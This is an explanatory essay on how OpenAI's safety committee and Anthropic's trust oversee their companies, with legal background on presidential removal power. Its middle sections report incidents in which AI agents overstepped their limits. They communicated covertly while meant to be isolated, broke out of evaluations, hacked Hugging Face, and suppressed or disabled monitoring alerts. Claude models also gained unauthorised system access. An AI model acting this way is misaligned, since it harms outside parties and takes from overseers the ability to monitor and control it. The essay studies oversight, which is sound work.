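The Supreme Court then weakened the legal basis for such protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same limit. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and took the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*,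 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", in a passage quoted by Texas Standard. On this view, voters can hold the president responsible for the government only if he controls the people who run it. The argument is strongest for officials who make rules or bring cases against companies, and weaker for those who only investigate and report, because voters and Congress often learn from them what the president's subordinates have done.

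According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress may not carry executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In a separate decision that day, the court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her post while her case continues. The administration had not given her a chance to answer the accusations against her, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

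LeBlanc and Felten could argue that their board does not exercise the president's power because it only reviews and advises. But they would be asking judges to infer a protection from removal that the law does not mention, shortly after the Supreme Court struck down one that Congress had made explicit. The inspectors general's case is different because the president must give notice but can still dismiss them. *Slaughter* does not directly settle whether Congress may require that notice.

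Overseers who work for Congress are safer from the president. The comptroller general, for example, heads Congress's audit office for a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Like Feinstein's investigators, he can find fault with an agency but cannot dismiss its head. *Slaughter* does not apply to private companies, whose charters can still protect a director from removal by the chief executive.

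## OpenAI since 2024: a safety committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the organisation it oversees from going ahead, a power the Senate's investigators lacked over the CIA. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business. They can halt the release of an AI model even if it has passed the company's own safety thresholds, and by May 2026 they had formally asked for a delay twice. That July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers during testing, when there was no release for the committee to halt.

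### A new board around the same chief executive

In March 2024 the three directors who took over after the 2023 crisis brought Altman back onto the board and added three newcomers, according to NTD's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors amid reshuffle*. The newcomers were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo of the delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs an infrastructure investment firm, joined in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025). Summers and Simo have since left.

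OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman, its chief executive, as a member, so he helped oversee the safety of his own company's models. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. The committee's authority comes from a written resolution of 15 September 2024 that needed every director's consent, so Altman, as a director, must have agreed to it.

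By late 2026 the charity's board had eleven members. Of the ten besides Altman, nine had joined as part of the settlement that reinstated him or later, so nearly the whole board is co-opted by Coles and colleagues' definition. This measure probably exaggerates his influence, since he was not on the board when it chose the three directors added in March 2024. But D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to dismiss him.

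### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The charity would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring.

Two state attorneys general could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in that state. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. Their terms, from October 2025, are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*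 (2025), which OpenAI signed.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares that alone elects the directors, whatever percentage it owns. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% (26% × 730/852), but it kept its right to choose the board. The special shares protect the charity's control in much the same way that Holmes's special shares protected her control as founder of Theranos.

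Under both documents, the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. Neither document uses that word for the Foundation's power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some power of removal. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that elect directors.

The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain welcomed this rule but regretted that it does not cover subjects such as lobbying. The rule will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants the revenue from a new model can usually find a safety argument for releasing it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued publicly that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times'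 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They may well be right, but their argument also supports selling more of OpenAI's products.

The attorneys general kept less power for themselves. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its exclusive right to appoint directors. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the agreement gives him no veto, and the Foundation's board may give up its special shares. He would presumably have to go to court to stop the board.

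### What the committee may see and stop

Under both sets of terms, the SSC oversees how OpenAI keeps its models safe and secure in development and deployment. It can demand precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The California terms add a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.

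It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or OpenAI's own use of an unreleased model. Neither document expressly lets it halt anything but a release. The approval right may reach further, since training is part of development, and the committee could argue that continuing to train a dangerous model is an action relating to safety. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September update. A committee that could block only releases would be an even weaker check at a laboratory that used a powerful scientific AI only for its own research, because the laboratory might never release anything.

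Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, but he has no vote. He must receive everything the directors regularly receive and any additional safety information they get. But much of what directors know comes from management, and neither document gives the committee direct technical access, such as its own copy of the logs or a right to test models without asking.

Another clause in California's agreement could fill that gap. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. With the board's support, the committee could demand its own engineers and a permanent connection to OpenAI's monitoring systems.

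By September 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone had used the clause this way. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no known staff for overseeing the company. It also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the Foundation does not run a laboratory. Still, a committee of part-time directors with no engineers of its own has to rely on the company's.

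### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board appoints the members of the SSC, and neither attorney general required protection for members whom their fellow directors want to remove. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the committee, three of its five members sit on both boards.

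OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the company's plans can ask better questions about them, and two separate boards might quarrel endlessly. But the Foundation's control is most useful when safety costs the company money, and then the nine people on both boards would have to overrule themselves. California's agreement requires them to take yearly training on their two sets of duties, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer.

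Most of the company's directors must be independent, and the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only executive on that board. Not For Private Gain nevertheless counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the Foundation's ten in early September. Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer. David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and their companies are also OpenAI customers.

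Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A large bank can buy its software elsewhere, so Vince has little to fear from annoying Altman. Taylor's start-up has more to lose because it builds its product on OpenAI's models, and Taylor chairs the board that would have to support the committee in a dispute.

### Two delays before the summer

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had resisted.

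Kolter is defending his own committee, but he was under oath, and company records could have contradicted him. The informal delays are plausible, since in the Israeli board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, boards ask for information far more often than they vote against management. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for a delay that would cost the company much.

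A release veto is easier to enforce than the dismissal of a chief executive. In 2023 the directors needed hundreds of employees to keep working under leaders the employees had not chosen. If the committee blocks a model, employees keep their jobs and their chief executive, and the company has to break a contract to release it anyway. Investors could still pressure the directors, but they would have less reason to do so over a delay of a few weeks than when the whole company seemed about to collapse.

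### The July breach

On 12 May, the day Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board inside the company's systems, its researchers later worked out. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. A team noticed them communicating that month but did not understand what it meant.

According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, staff had several chances to stop what followed. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

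The agents then got out again and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They stole credentials, copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had not monitored the models' reasoning during these evaluations, as it usually does. It realised what had happened about a week later, after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

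Nobody could have warned the committee about an attack that OpenAI had not noticed. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are a better test of the committee, because staff knew by then that something was wrong. In September Not For Private Gain did not know whether the committee had played any part in them or heard about the earlier escapes. Either the committee knew and let the tests resume, or nobody told it and it could not use its powers when they were needed. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, which gives it a role after the harm but not necessarily before the next incident.

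Even a well-informed committee would have depended on a long chain of reports. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A director who reads management's summary of such monitoring would not learn what the agents had hidden from the monitoring systems.

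### Pauses, and a release at the critical level

OpenAI became more cautious after the breach. In August it was preparing Astra, a new model that it thought might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI paused many training and evaluation jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. On 18 August it also announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

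OpenAI's restraint does not prove that its board imposed it. Managers had their own good reasons to stop, since agents had just broken into the company's systems and another embarrassment could have hurt its plans to go public. The safety committee may have insisted on these decisions, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Only if it insisted on them would they show that it can stop managers who want to continue.

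The release of Astra in early September is more informative. According to a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*), the committee has the final say on releasing models such as Astra. If so, the committee must have approved the release or at least chosen not to block it. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for critical-level models to the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra critical on 1 September without having done so.

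The decision may still have been sound. OpenAI had added isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's files and more monitoring. But the committee had no published standard that outsiders could use to check its judgement. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time of the TechCrunch report, and OpenAI did not answer the outlet's question about his views.

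### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. While working at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model might endanger people. The Foundation also cited his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can judge technical evidence themselves, and can do so better than Theranos's board or OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 could.

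In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he warns against treating these numbers as precise. A constant 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so he apparently expects the annual risk to rise.

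He gives two main reasons. AI systems may soon do AI research without people, and their improvements could speed up further research until progress is too fast to control. Developers also train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He asks outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

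Christiano has stated his views openly, which gives him some leverage. If he resigned in protest, employees and regulators would know what had worried him, whereas the directors in 2023 hadn't explained their concerns before they acted. But he has only one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board, and he is a nonvoting observer on the company's. His statement doesn't mention the observer role or whether his government work would require him to recuse himself from any decisions.

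The appointment also met a requirement from the attorneys general that a second director sit only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics, notes that OpenAI did this about six weeks before the deadline and calls it the bare minimum. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had itself said that a Foundation director would "transition" to serving there alone. Both phrases suggest that someone would leave the company's board. The Foundation instead added a well-qualified newcomer, which did not reduce the number of people who sit on both boards.

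### California sues the Foundation

Two attorneys general were monitoring OpenAI after the restructuring. California's agreement entitles Bonta's office to meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company managers every quarter, and to receive timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet in September 2026 he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued the company and the Foundation on 16 November.

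California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He claims it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. He also quotes Christiano, a new director of the charity being sued, as warning of an imminent loss of control.

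No court has tested these claims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. The same week, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

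If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, his regular meetings with OpenAI did not give him the information he needed. The committee might also be poorly informed, since a company that resists a subpoena may not be frank with part-time directors. But a company facing a lawsuit has legal reasons to withhold documents from a prosecutor, and those reasons don't apply to its own directors, so the committee may know much more than he does.

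The suit relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. A court could therefore limit testing in ways the committee may not have the power to, though it would probably act much more slowly than the committee.

Campaigners had already wanted Bonta to reopen the 2025 agreement. The Economic Security Project publicly asked him to examine, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the Foundation's governance protects it against conflicts of interest. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell those shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale. Even if they do, the nine directors who sit on both boards will have to worry about the company's daily share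 price.

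## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

At OpenAI, nine people sit on both the charity's board and the board of the company it controls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to keep the overseers separate by letting outsiders choose some of its directors. These outsiders are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who own no part of the company. Under the terms on which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the directors chosen by the trustees make up a majority of the board.

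The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

NDTV Profit explains that the trust can elect and remove directors, who can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trust cannot dismiss him itself.

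### A stockholder with no money in the company

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that letting directors weigh this purpose against profit was not enough. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to please them even when the law doesn't require it. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder that would not gain from the company's profits.

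It did so by adding a class of stock, Class T, to its charter and giving all of it to the trust. Class T lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Investors in that year's funding round and later ones received one board seat of their own.

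Anthropic phased in the trust's power partly because it thought young companies work best when they have few people to consult. It also wanted time to correct mistakes. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

Anthropic was similarly cautious in setting the rules for changing the trust. It expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

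*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, criticized this "failsafe". It objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details, including the threshold required. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors could have reached that threshold together, the trust would have depended on the people it was meant to balance.

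Anthropic's charter later addressed part of the objection. A rule change needed the votes of at least 75% of the directors as well as stockholder approval, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On a board of five with three directors elected by the trust, four would have had to agree, including at least two elected by the trust. The stockholders' threshold was 75% of most voting stock until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This secondary source also describes an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. The agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished, so it might have contained other ways to bypass the trustees.

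### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee three years later. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, and three charity heads, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees serve one-year terms. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic (2026).

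The company's executives therefore had some influence over the first trustees and may still have some over their successors. This is much less influence than most chief executives have over their boards, because the company is consulted but has no vote. A chief executive could still benefit if the trustees preferred candidates he was comfortable with.

One-year terms also let trustees drop a colleague by not reappointing them when the year ends. Anthropic doesn't explain in either announcement whether anyone can dismiss a trustee sooner.

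The announcements also do not give the trustees' pay. They rule out a financial stake in Anthropic, but a generous fee could also make a trustee reluctant to annoy the company. This is probably a small worry with trustees as well established as Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The announcements promise no financial stake only for the trustees, not for the directors they elect.

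Turnover may be a bigger problem. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, and by October only Shah, the chair, remained of the original five trustees. Bernanke joined in July. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, became a trustee on 21 October. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he filled one of two vacancies and that the fourth trustee was Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

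When trading began, two of the four trustees had served for less than five months. None had made a career in AI research, although Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Choosing such trustees would be reasonable if they only had to find good directors, but it leaves them badly placed to judge whether those directors are right about a dangerous model.

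### Four seats, one with a condition

Reports on the 2026 terms differ on how many directors the trust can freely choose. In September Reuters saw a draft prospectus in which the trust elected four of seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The other stockholders elected Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and board chair), and one person the company had not yet named. The Tech Portal reported the same split on the first day of trading.

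HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a more complicated arrangement, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and the other stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director.

The complicated version is probably right. HeadTopics used AI to rework other outlets' reporting and got at least one detail wrong. It describes "the trust and Class T shareholders" as nominating the seventh director, but the trust is the only Class T shareholder. However, thezvi, working from the prospectus, also counts the Class T directors as a majority and warns that one of their seats is "trickier". The accounts are consistent if the trust has four seats and needs the committee's consent for one of them. Reports that the trust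 elects and removes a majority would then be correct as a summary but omit the consent requirement.

The condition matters because Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic falls into this category because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report, carried by KSL, on the public filing. Anthropic has used the exemption to place Amodei on the committee, so a trust meant to be independent of the founders has helped a founder gain a role in vetting directors.

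HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee, but her membership alone would not give them control if independent directors outnumbered her. Anthropic otherwise follows the usual standard. Most of its directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express.

The four Class T directors are probably Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. All four joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, so Coles and colleagues would count them as co-opted. But the trust appointed at least Hastings and Kreps, and studies of ordinary companies cannot show whether directors chosen by a trust monitor better.

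### Counting to four

Under the usual Delaware rules, a motion to dismiss Dario Amodei would need four votes if all seven directors attended. He could vote on it himself. If he, his sister and the third director elected by the ordinary stockholders all opposed it, the motion would pass only if all four Class T directors voted for it.

If the director in the conditional seat sides with Amodei, the motion fails by three votes to four. The trustees could replace the three directors they choose freely, but the motion would still be one vote short. They could replace the director in the conditional seat only if the nominating committee agreed. Otherwise, they would have to persuade that director or the one in the third stockholder seat.

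If the trustees and the committee could not agree on who should fill the conditional seat, the board would have six members, and a three-to-three vote would defeat the motion. The charter before the flotation also gave a chief executive who sat on the board a second vote to break ties. If the new charter keeps that rule, he could use it to pass his own motions when a six-member board is tied.

Only the trust can nominate someone for the seat, which limits the committee's power. The founders can keep a friendly director there, but only one the trustees once thought suitable. The trustees would therefore do well to choose the most independent person they can find, since they may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

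If the directors were unwilling to act, the trustees would first have to agree to replace them. Presumably three of five trustees would be enough, although with only four in office they could split evenly. The new directors would then need time to learn what was wrong and vote. This would be slower than dismissing the chief executive directly, and it would give the chief executive warning. But the new directors would have to examine the evidence themselves, which might prevent a dismissal as poorly prepared as the one at OpenAI in 2023.

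### The founders' half of the votes

Anthropic's seven founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share of another special class, Class F. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic has five classes of common stock in all:

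| Class | Holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, with one share | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

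Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Four founders can therefore decide any ordinary stockholder vote, even if every other investor opposes them. Together, the founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options and similar rights. These shares were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's value with all such rights included.

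Elizabeth Holmes had more control over Theranos than any one founder has over Anthropic, because she could elect the whole board with her own votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei need two of the other five founders to vote with them. Four of those five could use the Class F share to vote Dario Amodei off the board. They may be the people best able to judge him, because unlike most directors they work at the laboratory and understand its models. But they may also be among the least likely to turn against him, because all seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since.

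According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry no right to profits, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock the staff have pledged to charity. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's employees apparently have a lawful way to help the founders override the trust, which could make a dispute less chaotic but would not help the trustees win.

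Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". Once no more than two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share's special rights begin to expire. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so investors could replace only about a third of it each year. In thezvi's view, the trust will run Anthropic from that point. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone outside the trust.

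### What the trustees can find out

The trustees also advise the board and senior managers on AI risks and on how to spread the technology's benefits, which gives them regular contact with the people they oversee. Their only published right to information is the notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. That should cover a merger, but probably not an executive's misuse of an unreleased model. Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives the trustees direct technical access or a right to order an outside review of the company's reports on risk.

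Anthropic does undergo outside review. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review by the testing group METR. It has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These checks are useful, but Anthropic arranged them. Trustees who could only read the results would depend on the company to choose a good reviewer and ask the right questions.

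The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Liddell and Narasimhan. Narasimhan knows how to question a claim about safety because a drug company must prove that its products are safe before it can sell them, but neither man is an AI researcher. KSL's report on the committee does not mention any power to stop a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

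Theranos's directors included people just as eminent, and they believed what its founder told them. Anthropic differs in that thousands of customers use its models every day and would notice if the models did not work. Customers can tell much less about models the company keeps for its own use.

### Protected from investors

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that investors cannot take control of the board. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but neither can vote its Class N shares on general matters. If the directors delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous, stockholders could sell their shares but could not elect a new majority, and the trustees would lose no money from the delay.

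In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to explain why this matters. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account, though the example doesn't show that they would have. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

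Anthropic has already given up some revenue by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Amodei promised on the first day of trading to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These choices and promises came from the company's managers, so they are evidence about Amodei's intentions but little evidence about what the trust could do if he changed his mind.

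The Los Angeles Times' critical commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that ordinary investors will have "zero voice" in running the company and must simply trust the seven founders. This is nearly right, since investors can vote but cannot win. The same problem worries people who care more about safety than about returns, because the structure protects the founders from the trustees as well as from investors. Under the current terms, the founders may need only one sympathetic director among the trust's four to keep Amodei in office.

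There is no public record of an open clash between the trust and Anthropic's managers. As with the Israeli boards that rarely opposed management, the lack of conflict does not show which side gives way. Departing trustees praised the executives' commitment to safety, but people who leave on good terms usually say such things. A public dispute in which the trust got its way would be better evidence that it can check executives.

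### If the directors dismissed him

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer would have reassured investors, but it is more ambiguous for anyone who wants the board to be able to remove a chief executive, because a structure that prevents a sudden dismissal may also prevent a justified one.

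The trust would give the directors one advantage after a dismissal. Neither the founders nor investors could vote out the three directors whom the trust freely chooses, so those directors could wait for a crisis to pass. The company would also keep its computing contracts, which it has spread across Google, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms, whereas OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone in 2023.

But those firms could also hire the staff, and employees have another reason to fear a crisis now that the company has gone public. Most existing stockholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell, though employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day. A dismissal in early 2027 could destroy much of their paper wealth before they could sell. If the shares fell by 24%, as Nvidia's did in Jensen Huang's absence, a company worth $2 trillion would lose $480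 billion in value.

The founders would lose heavily too. Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*, reports that each held a stake worth about $23 billion at the end of the first day of trading, after selling shares for about $280 million. A 24% fall would cost each of them about $5.5 billion, though they have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. The trustees could consider such a fall more calmly, but they would not be running the company.

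Amodei could remain a director after losing his job, because he holds one of the seats that the founders control. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC, since the reported grounds for leaving it include resignation but not dismissal without cause. If he did, he would help choose three of the seven directors overseeing his successor.

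## Rules on appointment, removal and technical access

A custodian can decide in its charter and contracts whether a dismissed chief executive keeps a say in choosing directors, as Dario Amodei might if Anthropic dismissed him. Such questions are best settled before a dispute, when nobody knows whom the answers will favour. The most important rules for a board cover how directors join, who can remove them or the chief executive, and what directors can learn without management's help. All of these rules have drawbacks. For example, strict tests for directors shrink the pool of candidates, and letting more people read a laboratory's records increases the risk of leaks.

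### Appointing the directors

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) think a special committee with enough time and expertise should often pick the first members of a board that oversees an AI company's conduct. Those members would then choose their successors. If the company kept making the appointments, it could gradually change the board's direction. An ethics board usually cannot dismiss a chief executive, but choosing its members raises much the same problems as choosing directors.

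Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram, began with a formation committee and now selects its own new members. Mistakes in a board's first appointments are hard to correct. Google, for example, closed an AI advisory council one week after announcing it because employees objected to two of its members.

A board that picks its own members can keep choosing people who share its blind spots. A custodian might therefore split the appointments. On a board of nine, the owners could elect three directors, a trust like Anthropic's LTBT three, and a scientific academy three. The chief executive often knows who understands the asset, so he could suggest candidates and comment on others, but without a vote or veto. Such a board may divide into factions, though, and an academy might treat its seats as honours for retiring members.

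Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice. Whoever decides on renewal therefore has leverage over the members. A non-renewable six-year term would avoid this. If three of the nine seats fell vacant every two years, a chief executive who gained influence over appointments would also need two rounds of appointments, two years apart, to get a friendly majority. However, the board would have to keep a weak director for six years, and would lose good directors just as they had learned how the organisation works.

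Rules that bar directors from having financial ties to the company need to cover free use of the asset, which the New York Stock Exchange's independence test may miss. The rules could require directors to declare any use of the asset by themselves, their relatives and their employers, and the board's own staff could check these declarations against records of its use. A complete ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who know the asset best, because they work for organisations that depend on it, and these are usually its customers.

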